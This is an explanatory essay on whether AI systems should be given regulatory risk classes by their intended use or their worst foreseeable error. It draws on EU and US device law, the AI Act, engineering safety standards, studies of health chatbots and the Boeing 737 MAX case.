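# Classifying AI systems by their worst foreseeable error rather than their intended use

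## Intended use and worst foreseeable error as two bases for a risk class

A risk class is a legal or technical category that determines how much checking a product must undergo. Regulators cannot examine everything, so an outside body inspects some products before sale, makers vouch for others themselves, and the rest face no special requirements. Medical devices in the United States have had risk classes since the 1970s. The European Union's AI Act now classifies AI systems in a similar way, and the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, classify their own by testing for dangerous abilities. A system's class can be based on what the provider says the system is for, or on the worst harm that could foreseeably follow when it goes wrong. The two often lead to the same class, but when they don't, the choice between them can determine whether anyone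 outside the company examines the system before people rely on it.

### What a class decides

The stakes of choosing a risk class are clearest in medical devices. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. The maker of a class I device draws up the technical documentation, declares that the device conforms and puts it on the market. From class IIa upwards, a notified body must be involved. This is an independent organisation that checks higher-risk products before sale in the EU. For class IIa, it examines the documentation of at least one representative device in each category, and its certificates last at most five years. A few class I products, such as those with a measuring function, also need a notified body, but only to check that feature. The European Commission has proposed revising these rules, and Parliament aims to vote on its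 position in early 2027, according to a progress note from the Council of the EU (2026).

The US Food and Drug Administration sorts about 1,700 generic types of medical device into three classes, according to its guide *Classify Your Medical Device*. Class I devices need only meet general controls, class II devices must also meet special controls, and class III devices normally need premarket approval, the agency's most demanding review. About 74% of class I devices are exempt from premarket notification, the lighter filing that most class II devices require.

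*Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026) gives spam filters and video game AI as examples of systems at the AI Act's lowest risk level, which carries minimal obligations or none. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes this level, minimal risk, as a residual category that takes in every system the other levels leave out. A system can therefore be classed as minimal risk without anyone having found it harmless.

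### The two bases

A system's intended use is what the provider says it is for in its instructions, documentation and marketing. EU law calls this the "intended purpose". The worst foreseeable error is the most harmful failure that one can reasonably expect from the system in its real setting, whether the output is wrong, late or missing.

Suppose a company sells a phone app for keeping a photographic diary of moles. Each month the user photographs the same patch of skin, and the app reports "changed" or "no change". Its intended use is keeping a diary, which seems to warrant a class with few duties or none. The worst foreseeable error of the same app is reporting "no change" when a melanoma is growing. The user could then put off seeing a doctor for six months and die of a cancer that was treatable at the start, which points to a class with outside review.

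Intended use can also put a system in a higher risk class than its worst foreseeable error would. Software that rereads biopsy slides for cancer after two pathologists have signed their report has a serious intended use. But if it misses a tumour, the patient is no worse off than without the software, provided the pathologists do not read faster because they know the software will check the slides after them.

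Actual rules combine the two bases. The FDA makes a device's class depend on its intended use and also treats the risk to patients and users as a major factor. According to a Council of the EU document, European device classes depend on both intended purpose and inherent risks. Some dependence on use is unavoidable because software harms people mostly through what they do with its output. *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, treats two otherwise identical products with different intended contexts of use as distinct devices. For example, a scan reader intended for specialists has a different worst error from the same scan reader intended for patients at home.

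The disagreement is over whose account of the use should determine the risk class. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) splits risk into the weight a system's output carries relative to other evidence and the consequence of a wrong decision based on that output. The mole app's maker would say its output carries little weight, since a diary only assists memory. But for a user at home with no dermatologist and no other evidence, that output may carry nearly all the weight.

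A second difference concerns likelihood. The Medical Device Regulation defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A class based on the worst foreseeable error depends heavily on severity, partly because experts have no agreed method for estimating the probability that software fails. IMDRF notes this problem and suggests setting that probability to 1 and estimating the rest of the risk from other factors. The assessor then assumes that the app will at some point be wrong about a melanoma, and asks how likely someone is to receive the wrong answer and act on it, and how severe the resulting harm would be. Nearly any software could lead to a death through a long enough chain of unlikely events, so the assessment has to include only foreseeable ones. Deciding where to end the chain is a matter for hazard analysis.

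### Error, misuse and attack

People discussing what could go wrong tend to treat as one three kinds of event that need different evidence. All three can happen with the mole app.

An error within the intended use is a wrong output for someone who followed the instructions. For example, the user photographs the mole in good light, and the app reports "no change" even though the mole has grown.

Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended use that one can expect from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. It does not require any intent to harm. For example, an app's instructions may state that it does not diagnose, but a worried user with a long wait for an appointment may still read "no change" as "not cancer" and cancel the appointment.

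Deliberate misuse by a hostile person is different again. An applicant for life insurance feeds the app doctored photographs to produce a clean record.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, distinguishes careless use from hostile use with the example of a hammer, which a user can handle badly or turn into a weapon. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, instead compared the use that led to the harm with the provider's purpose. Its coders counted any use inconsistent with that purpose as misuse, even when the system worked as designed. They did not judge whether a misuse was reasonably foreseeable, which the coding rules treat as a legal question. That limit is sensible for sorting incident reports, but a person assigning a risk class to a system has to judge foreseeability, because it determines which misuses the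 class should take into account.

Whether a harm counts as error or misuse also depends on the provider's wording. The death in the example results from an error if the maker of the mole app describes it as "for monitoring moles", but from misuse if the maker writes "photo diary only". In the second case, the provider can argue that the death lies outside what the app was for. A class based on the worst foreseeable error depends less on this wording because it reflects how people use the app in practice, where they predictably take "no change" as reassurance.

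There is a mathematical reason to keep hostile use apart. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a framework for deciding whether to deploy AI systems, writes the expected loss from failures as a product:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given the failure) × average severity of that harm

For misuse the formula changes:

expected loss = P(attempt) × P(success, given the attempt and the controls) × average severity if it succeeds

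The two formulas look alike, but the probability of an attempt changes in response to the system and its controls, because a fraudster, unlike a melanoma, studies the system and adapts to it. A test result therefore holds only for the version tested and the effort the testers put in.

Srivastava also treats harm that occurs without any failure as a separate category. A tool can correctly rank three patients for the only free ambulance, and two of them will still have to wait. That harm comes from neither error nor misuse, so a risk class based strictly on the worst foreseeable error would miss it. The framework is a specification that Srivastava has not yet tested in practice, but this distinction does not depend on how well the rest of it works.

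### Classing comes before managing

A system's risk class determines how much scrutiny it gets. The provider then manages the system's risks, using alarms, usage limits, staff training or a second reader to reduce the danger. Kaminski's 2023 law review article, *Regulating the Risks of AI*, treats classification and risk management as different traditions of regulation. In one, the state allocates oversight and enforcement according to the risks that products pose. In another, exemplified by the standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, an organisation manages the risks of its own operations.

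IMDRF advises that categorisation should come before risk controls are put in place and should not be based on residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the controls are working. Srivastava adopts the same rule, so a strong control lowers the residual risk but does not change the inherent classification. Without this rule, a provider could cite a safeguard to get a lower class and so avoid the inspection that would have shown whether the safeguard works.

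This separation between risk class and controls is hard to maintain for human review. Oversight credit is a lower risk class given because a person is expected to catch the system's errors. On a strict reading, that person is a control and should not lower the class. Yet IMDRF's list of what an intended use statement may contain includes how the outputs fit into the clinical workflow, and its sample wording covers how they contribute to the final decision. "A radiologist reads every film" can therefore enter the classification as part of the product description, even though it describes a control. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and look less carefully oneself, makes oversight credit doubtful. Srivastava would grant it only if reviewers can block or reverse the action, and only after a test that plants errors at a realistic workload and measures how many they catch.

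### Failures that give no sign

The errors that make classification hardest are the less noticeable ones. After a false alarm, a nurse comes to the bedside or a second doctor checks the scan, and within minutes somebody knows that the machine was wrong.

A false negative is a case that the system reports as clear even though it has the condition the system is meant to detect. A pass decision is an output, such as "normal", "low risk" or "approved", that lets a case through without further attention. A false negative in the form of a pass decision therefore closes the case. A silent failure is any failure that gives no sign that it has happened, including both wrong pass decisions and missing alerts.

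A system can fail to raise an alert because it judged wrongly or because it was not running. In a Danish trial published in 2021, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a model analyzed emergency calls in Copenhagen for signs of cardiac arrest. The service received 226,130 calls, but because of downtime the model processed only 169,049 of them (74.7%), leaving about 57,000 unanalyzed. The researchers knew this from their records, but someone who sees only the alerts cannot tell whether the model has found nothing or has stopped working.

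Wrong pass decisions are hard to see because nobody reviews a case that was passed. A missed tumour may surface a year later at another hospital, where the staff have no reason to ask what software cleared the earlier film. Complaints to the provider will therefore tend to make false alarms look more common, and misses less common, than they are. Finding the misses requires rechecking cases that look finished. When researchers in the Copenhagen region tested software that clears normal chest X-rays, two thoracic radiologists set the reference standard and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the software's answers, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Few hospitals could do that every day and still save any time by using the software.

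*AI and Human Oversight* lists three factors to weigh in the consequence of a wrong decision: the severity of the harm, its probability, and whether anyone can detect the error before the harm occurs. A silent failure is hard to detect almost by definition, so it may belong in a higher risk class than an equally severe error that is easier to notice.

The risk class also depends on how harm is defined. IMDRF suggests that assessors of software count a reduction in effectiveness as harm, including when data are absent or arrive at the wrong time. An assessor who counts only the injuries a device inflicts will tend to give a low class to a system whose dangerous error is to do nothing. If a program missed a melanoma, for example, such an assessor would attribute the injury to the disease rather than the program.

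The Medical Device Regulation requires a notified body to verify a product's class before quoting a price for the work. A maker that wrongly puts its software in class I may never approach a notified body, so this check can miss the products that most need it. Public authorities may still find the mistake once the product is on the market.

### Three systems

The first of three recurring examples is ChestLink, Oxipit's software for reporting on chest X-rays. It sorts films into "high-confidence normal" and everything else, writes the reports for the normal ones without a radiologist, and leaves the rest to people. According to Sectra, the imaging company that agreed to buy Oxipit, most AI in radiology instead flags findings or suggests measurements for a radiologist, who still completes the report.

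The emergency-call example comes from *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), which tested a tool in central Sweden for moments when more patients need an ambulance than there are ambulances free. A nurse has already judged each of these patients to be low priority. The tool uses the nurse's notes, recorded answers and details such as the patient's age to predict four outcomes, including abnormal findings when the crew arrives and transport to hospital with lights and sirens. It combines the predictions into one score and marks the patient with the highest score, in red when the model's confidence is high and in orange when it is low. The dispatcher confers with the nurses and sends the ambulance. The other patients get no mark and wait for the next ambulance.

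The last example is a frontier model that answers questions, writes code and carries out tasks for any user. Its developer has tested it for dangerous abilities and judged it to be below a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a frontier developer must apply stronger safeguards. The developer therefore releases the model without those safeguards.

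## Writing the intended use and testing what the wording leaves out

An intended-use statement is often only a sentence or two, but it can determine whether an outside body examines the system. A useful one covers what the system does, who uses it and in what setting, which patients or other people it assesses, where its output enters the workflow, and what happens to the cases it does not flag.

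The Swedish ambulance tool shows how much the wording can hide. A maker could truthfully describe it as "decision support that helps dispatchers prioritise ambulances". From that sentence, nobody could work out who might get hurt. A fuller version would read:

> When more low-priority patients are waiting than ambulances are free, the software ranks the patients for the dispatcher and marks the one with the highest score. A nurse has already assessed each patient by phone. The dispatcher consults the nurses before sending the ambulance. Patients without a mark wait for the next one.

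Only the last sentence shows that a patient with a wrongly low score may get worse at home. It is also a reason to ask the maker whether anyone phones patients while they wait.

Writers tend to leave out what happens to the cases a detector doesn't flag. Aiken (2021), in *Classifying AI Systems*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), briefly describes several systems in real use. One scans luggage and alerts an officer when it predicts a weapon, but the description doesn't mention what happens to a bag with a knife that the scanner marks as benign. Another bookmarks seized files that may show child abuse, and its description doesn't mention the files it leaves unmarked. The description of a radiation monitor for port traffic is better because it mentions that the system releases cargo as well as holding it. Aiken wrote these descriptions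 for a survey, not for a regulator, but anyone describing a detector can easily make the same omission because it is natural to focus on what the system detects.

For the other items, a provider can borrow from *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, which lists what reports on clinical language models should contain. The list includes the patient population, the task, human oversight and known failure modes. It also includes the model version and dates of use, because vendors sometimes change commercial models without announcing it. The paper lists harmful omissions among the outcomes researchers should measure.

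### Who controls the wording

In EU device law, a product's intended purpose governs whether it is a medical device and which class it belongs to. *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of a chatbot for stroke survivors by design researchers and legal scholars, illustrates the rule with a wooden stick. The stick is a food accessory when sold for ice lollies, but a medical device if the maker intends doctors to hold down tongues with it.

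The manufacturer declares the purpose, and regulators assess the declaration. According to Marsfeldt and colleagues, regulators look at a chatbot's overall function, so an occasional stray answer does not change its status. Repeated answers outside the stated purpose may lead regulators to reassess it. If a chatbot has several roles, the riskiest intended role usually determines its classification.

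Article 3(12) of the AI Act also defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its specific context and conditions, as set out in the provider's instructions, promotional or sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Article 3(13) places reasonably foreseeable misuse outside the intended purpose, which seems to let a provider avoid a high-risk classification by listing the dangerous uses as forbidden.

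Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses, particularly when they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Merely excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the product's presentation, examples or positioning promote it. Any limits must be clear, concrete and coherent across all the materials.

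The European Commission published these draft guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Under the draft, a provider can apparently keep a use outside the intended purpose by excluding it clearly and consistently everywhere, even if users will predictably ignore the exclusion.

The US rule, eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (21 CFR 801.4), allows more kinds of evidence. It defines intended use as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the labelling. Their statements can show that intent, as can the product's design or composition and the circumstances of its distribution. The rule gives the example of a firm that knows people are using its product for a purpose for which it is neither labelled nor advertised.

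When the FDA last amended the rule, some commenters argued that only promotional claims should count as evidence of intended use. The agency replied in the Federal Register's *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (2021) that a claims-only test would let sellers avoid regulation by omitting claims or making false ones. It cited a 1985 appeal ruling that products labelled "incense" and "not for drug use" were drugs, because the overall circumstances showed that the vendor meant them as cocaine substitutes. In another case, a man imported the active ingredient of a cough suppressant and sold it for recreational use, and five customers died within four months. The substance was not a controlled drug, so prosecutors relied on the FDA's statute.

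Most of the cases the FDA cites concern drugs, though a few involve devices. In 1989, for example, a federal court in Utah accepted a steriliser's actual use in surgery as evidence of its intended use. The Supreme Court has never settled whether claims are the only evidence that can establish intent. In a 2000 tobacco case, four dissenting justices said they are not, and the majority declined to decide. It is uncertain how far judges would extend this reasoning to a chatbot.

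The US rule also has a limit that protects manufacturers. If the FDA has authorised or exempted a device, it will not infer a new intended use solely because the manufacturer knows that health care providers use the device for another purpose. Doctors often use devices in ways the label doesn't cover, and without this limit a manufacturer might need new clearance each time it learned of such a use. Because the limit covers only these devices and only use by health care providers, on its face it would not help the developer of an unregulated chatbot who knows that the public asks it for diagnoses.

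### One model under three descriptions

Suppose a company sells the same language model in three ways. The table applies the EU analysis by Marsfeldt and colleagues to each description.

| | Wellness tool | Aid to clinicians | Triage service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's wording | "Helps you build healthy habits" | "Suggests diagnoses for a doctor to consider" | "Find out how urgently you need care" |
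| Who reads the answer | A member of the public | A doctor | A patient who has not yet seen a clinician |
| EU device law | Usually outside it | Class IIa at least | Class IIa at least, and IIb or III if an error could cause serious or irreversible harm |
| EU AI Act | Limited risk: the provider must tell users that they are talking to an AI | High risk | High risk |
| Possible error | Reassures a person who is having a stroke | The same | The same |

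The aid to clinicians can also rise above class IIa, depending on the possible harm and on whether the doctor's review is meaningful, though the rules for medical software are contested on this point. US law has a similar boundary at the low end. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) reports that products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease are medical devices, while tools that only encourage healthy habits are not. Chatbots framed as wellness products therefore bypass FDA evaluation.

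Small changes in how a chatbot presents the same medical knowledge can bring it under device law. In the analysis by Marsfeldt and colleagues, a chatbot can explain that a drooping face and a weak arm may indicate a stroke and remain a health educator outside device law. If it instead tells users that they may be having a stroke and should seek emergency care, and its designers built it to assess reported symptoms this way, it may be performing triage.

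Suppose someone writes that one side of their face has felt odd since lunch, and asks whether it could be tiredness. The model answers that tiredness is the likely cause and suggests an early night. That is a wrong pass decision, and the model can produce it under all three descriptions. Extra training and built-in instructions may make it rarer, but the provider cannot list everything a general model might output. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that even after a provider has adapted a model to one medical task, the model's general capabilities conflict with EU device rules, which expect the provider to define and estimate its risks.

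The intended-use description affects how many people encounter the error and what they do next. A triage service will receive many more messages about strokes than a wellness app, and its users will be readier to act on the answer, which is a good reason to put it in a higher class. A doctor using the clinical aid may notice that the answer is wrong, but a wellness app user may have nobody to check it with, and that version gets the least outside scrutiny.

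Classifying AI systems by intended use can also discourage providers from adding safeguards. Marsfeldt and colleagues consider a chatbot that collects questionnaires from stroke patients for a research registry, including a question about thoughts of self-harm. If the answers are used only for aggregate research, the chatbot stays outside device law. If it also alerts a clinician when a patient reports such thoughts, it becomes a medical device, probably in class IIb. Adding a standard message with a helpline number generally does not change its classification. On device classification alone, a chatbot that does not respond to the patient's answer is easier to sell, though its provider may still face liability for foreseeable harm under national law.

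### Device-like output and disclaimers

Providers of general chatbots typically state that their products are not for medical decisions. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that the public increasingly uses these chatbots for health decisions anyway. ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*.

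*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of what the models produce, and it covers mental health. The researchers wrote 19 short case descriptions, each in three versions, in the voices of a clinician, a caregiver and the person affected. They paired each version with each of five questions about what the model would recommend, and put every pair to 41 models three times, which produced 35,055 answers. They then used one of the 41 models, GPT-5.6 Luna, to extract the treatments and other resources named in the answers, and checked a sample of its work against human coders.

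The answers named an average of about 14 treatments or resources each and recommended 85% of them. About 85% of answers advised seeing a professional, but only 11% included a disclaimer that the model was not a doctor or not qualified to give medical advice. Twenty-one of the models included this disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their answers, while one model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, included it in 91%.

The answers varied greatly with who seemed to be asking. Advice to see a professional appeared in 95% of answers to caregivers and patients but in 66% of answers to clinicians. When the question was open, one drug for binge-eating disorder came up in 92% of answers to clinicians and 18% of answers to patients. Clinicians also got doses more often. Part of this difference may arise because the clinician's version of the question always named the diagnosis, while the patient's version named it for only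 seven of the 17 disorders.

Flathers and colleagues found that general models, when asked, recommend treatments for a particular person's condition. A provider that listed this as its system's function would have trouble calling the system a wellness tool. The researchers deliberately worked without an answer key, so they did not measure how often the advice was wrong. They also used the models directly, without the instructions and filters that consumer apps add.

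Earlier studies seem to disagree about how often chatbots warn their users. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked successive models 500 medical questions, three times each. Disclaimers fell from 26.3% of answers for 2022 models to 0.97% for 2025 models, although the 2022 figure rests on a single model. Across all years, disclaimers appeared in 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of those about medication safety. By contrast, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, asked four models 227 real patient questions and found that 881 of the 908 answers (97%) advised consulting a professional. This advice tended to be stronger in more urgent cases.

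The two studies counted different things. Sharma and colleagues counted explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional, but not advice such as "see your doctor". Reis and colleagues graded each answer by its strongest referral or disclaimer. Flathers and colleagues measured both in the same answers and found the same gap. Answers from current models usually include a referral to a doctor but rarely a statement that the answer itself is not medical advice.

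Neither kind of warning changes the rest of the answer. According to Marsfeldt and colleagues, advising people to see a clinician does not give a chatbot a medical purpose, but the chatbot comes closer to falling under device law when it assesses a user's information and makes recommendations for that user's case. They also observe that general-purpose chatbots typically stay outside device law because their makers do not intend a medical use and attach disclaimers. If the disclaimers have largely gone from the answers, staying outside device law depends more on the terms of service and notices elsewhere in the product.

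The problem is sharper with specialised products. Marsfeldt and colleagues cite a count of 1,055 customised health chatbots as of September 2024. None had approval from EU, US or Australian device regulators, though 59% presented themselves as a medical expert in their name or description. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes products that stay in the "wellness" category while using phrases such as "clinical-grade AI". Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025), in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck*, argue in effect that chatbots which act as therapists belong under medical regulation whatever their makers call them. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue similarly that the intended use of OpenAI's ChatGPT Health already includes diagnosis from symptoms and that the FDA should step in. These arguments concern what the law should cover and do not bind any regulator.

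An assessor can test a statement of intended use before accepting it by comparing it with the advertisements, sample conversations and app-store page, where makers tend to be less careful than in the terms of service. The assessor can also send the system the questions its users will probably ask, once as a patient and once as a clinician. If the answers name a treatment, a dose or a degree of urgency for the person described, the statement should list that as a function. Often nobody looks at a case the system hasn't flagged, so the assessor should also follow one through the workflow and write down who, if anyone, would look at it next and after how long.

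### The case for intended use

Despite these gaps, intended use has advantages that explain why legislators keep choosing it. A regulator can know it before anyone relies on the product, because the instructions and sales materials exist at launch, when evidence about real errors may not. The FDA rejected a proposal to rely on controls after sale, pointing out in the Federal Register that Congress created premarket review partly because later enforcement does not stop consumers from being harmed first. A classification that had to wait for evidence of actual use would have the same weakness.

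Intended use also determines who is responsible. A company that makes wooden sticks does not have to run clinical studies just because a doctor might use one on a patient's throat. A manufacturer that claims a medical purpose must support the claim, and cannot blame the doctor for relying on it. Responsibility can also shift when the purpose changes. Under the AI Act, a company that repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use may take on the provider's duties, as the European Commission notes in its draft. Under a similar rule in the eCFR text, a distributor or seller who intends a different use from the manufacturer's must supply labelling that matches the new use. If the class depended on every foreseeable use, the developer of a general model could be responsible for thousands of products it had never seen.

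There is also some evidence that people class systems more consistently when they know what the systems are used for. For the CSET study, Aiken recruited 361 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, in September and December 2020. Each read short descriptions of three to five systems and classified them using one of four frameworks, for a total of 1,831 classifications. Three of the frameworks covered only a system's autonomy and impact, and the fourth covered nine characteristics. Aiken called a rating consistent if at least 65% of respondents chose the same level, and accurate if that level matched the experts' choice.

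Under the best of the two-part frameworks, 44% of ratings were both consistent and accurate. Classifications varied more when a description lacked a specific use. One such system scored the quality of face photographs, but its description only implied the sector. Respondents placed it in several industries, and 64% thought it posed a risk to fundamental rights, although its role was to help developers refine facial recognition software. They found a credit-scoring system, which clearly belongs in lending, much easier to place.

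This support is weaker than it looks. Aiken did not compare responses to the same description with and without the intended use, so the difference may come from the systems themselves. Facial recognition, for example, was already controversial. Agreement also does not guarantee a correct answer: 76% of respondents rated the autonomy of a tool for predicting drug interactions as medium, while the experts rated it as low.

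Under that same two-part framework, the respondents rated impact consistently for five of eight systems but autonomy for only two. The framework defined high impact as output that could lead to death or to serious risks to security, civil rights or an organisation's functions, so rating impact is close to judging the worst error. Knowing the intended use may therefore help people judge the possible harm, which would make the intended-use statement a good starting point for classing by worst foreseeable error too. The inconsistent autonomy ratings are a problem for oversight credit, because an assessor who grants it has to judge how much of the decision a person really makes.

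## Finding the worst foreseeable error and deciding where to stop

A hazard analysis starts from the functions in the intended-use statement and works out how each could fail and who would get hurt. Engineers have done this for aircraft, cars and chemical plants for decades, and most of the method carries over to AI. The steps are:

1. List each function, including those that consist of leaving something alone, such as keeping a film out of a radiologist's queue.
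2. For each function, ask what follows if the output is wrong, late or missing, and what follows if the system reports "normal" when it could not read the input.
3. Trace each failure forward through the people and machines that receive it, until somebody comes to harm or somebody stops it. Note what that person would need to see in order to stop it.
4. Rate the severity of the harm at the end of each chain.
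5. Strike out chains that nobody could reasonably foresee, and write down why.
6. Assign the class that fits the most severe harm left on the list.

Step 2 lists unreadable input separately because a detector can easily treat it as a clean case. Software that reports "no finding" whenever it detects nothing will report the same for a blank or badly exposed X-ray, unless a separate check rejects the image first. A product like ChestLink should include such an image among those it leaves to radiologists.

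The Swedish ambulance tool shows what the record might look like. The failures in this table are hypothetical.

| Failure | What follows | Who would notice | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong: a patient with early sepsis gets a low score | The ambulance goes to somebody else | Probably nobody, unless the patient phones back | Death |
| Late: the mark appears after the ambulance has left | The dispatcher and nurses choose without it | The dispatcher | As without the tool |
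| Missing: the software is down and marks nobody | The same | The dispatcher, if the screen shows that the tool is off | As without the tool, while staff stay in practice |
| Unreadable input: the nurse's notes fail to load, so the software scores the patient on age alone | The patient gets no mark and waits | Probably nobody | Death |

The first and last failures both appear on the dispatcher's screen as a patient without a mark. They also lead to the worst harm, so they determine the system's class.

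### How engineers grade a failure

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, distinguishes a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, from a hazardous situation, in which people are exposed to it. Team-NB's *Frequently Asked Questions related to the Implementation of EN 62304:2006* (2013), guidance from the European association of notified bodies, gives an example. A program imports a set of images and flips one during processing. The flipped image is the hazard. The hazardous situation arises when the doctor mistakes the left side for the right, and the harm is the amputation of the wrong leg.

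ISO 14971 defines risk the same way the Medical Device Regulation does. The training firm Medical Device HQ points out that the probability in that definition has two parts, which in the standard are the chance that the hazardous situation arises and the chance that it then leads to harm. The manufacturer estimates both and compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk. If it cannot estimate the probability, it lists the possible consequences and works from those. ISO 14971 supplies the chains of events that an assessor needs to assign a class, but it doesn't assign the class itself.

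IEC 62304, the standard for developing medical software, assigns classes that determine how much of the development work a manufacturer must document. These classes do not map onto the legal device classes. In the simplified version given by the Johner Institute, a German consultancy on medical device rules, software is in class A if it cannot injure anyone, class B if it can cause only non-serious injury, and class C if it can cause death or serious injury. Software counts as class C until someone classifies it.

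The assessor assumes that the software will fail, as IMDRF also suggests. The 2006 edition of IEC 62304 set the probability of failure at 100%, and some auditors applied that figure to every risk calculation, so almost no standalone program could show an acceptable risk. The Johner Institute explains that the 2015 amendment kept the assumption only for classification, so manufacturers may use realistic estimates elsewhere. The institute suggests that new software, if properly developed and almost completely tested, should fail in no more than one use in a hundred.

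Assuming that a machine-learning classifier will fail is hardly an exaggeration, because it makes some errors on almost any large set of real cases. A hospital that runs one on 50,000 films a year should expect wrong answers, but what happens after each one is uncertain.

The 2006 edition of IEC 62304, with its 2015 amendment, is still current. The Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that a second edition may not appear until 2029. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), a software vendor's guide updated in October, describes a draft with two levels, the higher covering the current classes B and C.

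Aircraft engineers carry out a functional hazard assessment early in the design. They take each function, imagine it lost or malfunctioning, and grade the effect on the aircraft and the people aboard as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The grade determines how improbable the manufacturer must show the failure to be. In the usual guidance, the limits per flight hour are about one in 100,000 for a major failure, one in ten million for a hazardous one and one in a billion for a catastrophic one. Engineers grade severity before considering probability, so a manufacturer can't lower the grade by promising that the failure will be rare.

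Aviation also grades losses that the crew knows about separately from those it doesn't. The 1996 edition of ARP4761, the industry's guidelines for safety assessment, gives the example of an aircraft that can no longer slow down after landing. If a warning alerts the crew in flight, they can choose a longer runway, alert the fire service and prepare the passengers, and the failure is graded as hazardous. If there is no warning, the crew discovers the same failure on the runway, and the grade rises to catastrophic.

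When applying this distinction to AI, an assessor should list "the tool is down and the screen shows it" and "the tool is down and the screen looks normal" separately in the analysis, each with its own severity.

ISO 26262, the standard for electronic systems in cars, grades each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from no injury to probable death, and exposure reflects how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter. Controllability reflects how many drivers, or other people at risk, could avoid the harm. The three grades together determine a level from A to D, with D the strictest. Lesser hazards need only ordinary quality management.

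Suppose a failure could kill people in a situation drivers meet all the time. It gets level D if fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm, C if at least 90% but fewer than 99% could, and B if at least 99% could. These thresholds determine how much credit the classification gives for human oversight. An assessor can test the percentages, although engineers often have to estimate them before any car exists.

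Exposure ratings can mislead assessors who apply them to AI. Ambulance shortages may be uncommon, which suggests a low rating for the Swedish tool. But the tool runs only during shortages, so all its errors happen when they matter.

### Putting a number on an undetected failure

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, covers equipment that sits idle until something goes wrong, such as a valve that should shut off gas when the pressure rises. A stuck valve goes unnoticed until someone tests it or an emergency occurs. Engineers therefore calculate the average probability that the equipment will fail on demand, meaning when it is needed.

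Let λ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures per hour, and T the number of hours between tests. Right after a test, the equipment works. After t hours, the probability that it has failed is about λt, as long as that number is small. It therefore climbs steadily from zero to λT just before the next test, and its average over the interval is half the final value:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

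With one such failure per million hours and a yearly test, λ is 0.000001 and T is 8,760. The result is 0.00438, so the equipment would fail in roughly one emergency in 230. Testing the same equipment daily reduces the figure to 0.000012.

The formula shows why a silent failure needs a shorter test interval or a stricter class than one that is noticed immediately. Exposure to an obvious fault lasts only until it is repaired, but a hidden fault goes undetected for half the test interval on average, which is six months with a yearly test. An AI system that raises alerts can be tested with a planted case that should trigger one. For example, a hospital could run a known abnormal film through its software every morning and check that the software flags it.

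The calculation assumes that the test finds every fault and that the repair takes no time. It also covers only faults that begin at a particular moment, such as a crashed process or a disconnected camera. If a model has never been able to recognise a rare kind of melanoma, it has no such moment of failure and will keep passing a daily test that uses an ordinary melanoma. Finding that weakness requires measuring the model's sensitivity on the cases it tends to miss.

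### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which brought the nose down by automatically moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. The original version relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

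Boeing considered that MCAS might act when it shouldn't and rated this failure "major" in normal flight, according to the US accident investigators' report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (NTSB, 2019). A "major" failure has effects such as reduced control or a heavier workload for the crew, and is two steps below catastrophic.

The grade depended on what the pilots would do. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise the unwanted movement and act immediately to counter it, without needing exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that if the movement continued, they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser and switch off the electric trim. US guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

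Boeing did test pilots in a simulator, but the simulation reproduced only the stabiliser's movement. It left out possible causes, such as a faulty sensor, and the other warnings that the same fault would set off. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, pilots repeated the simulator evaluation and the grade stayed the same.

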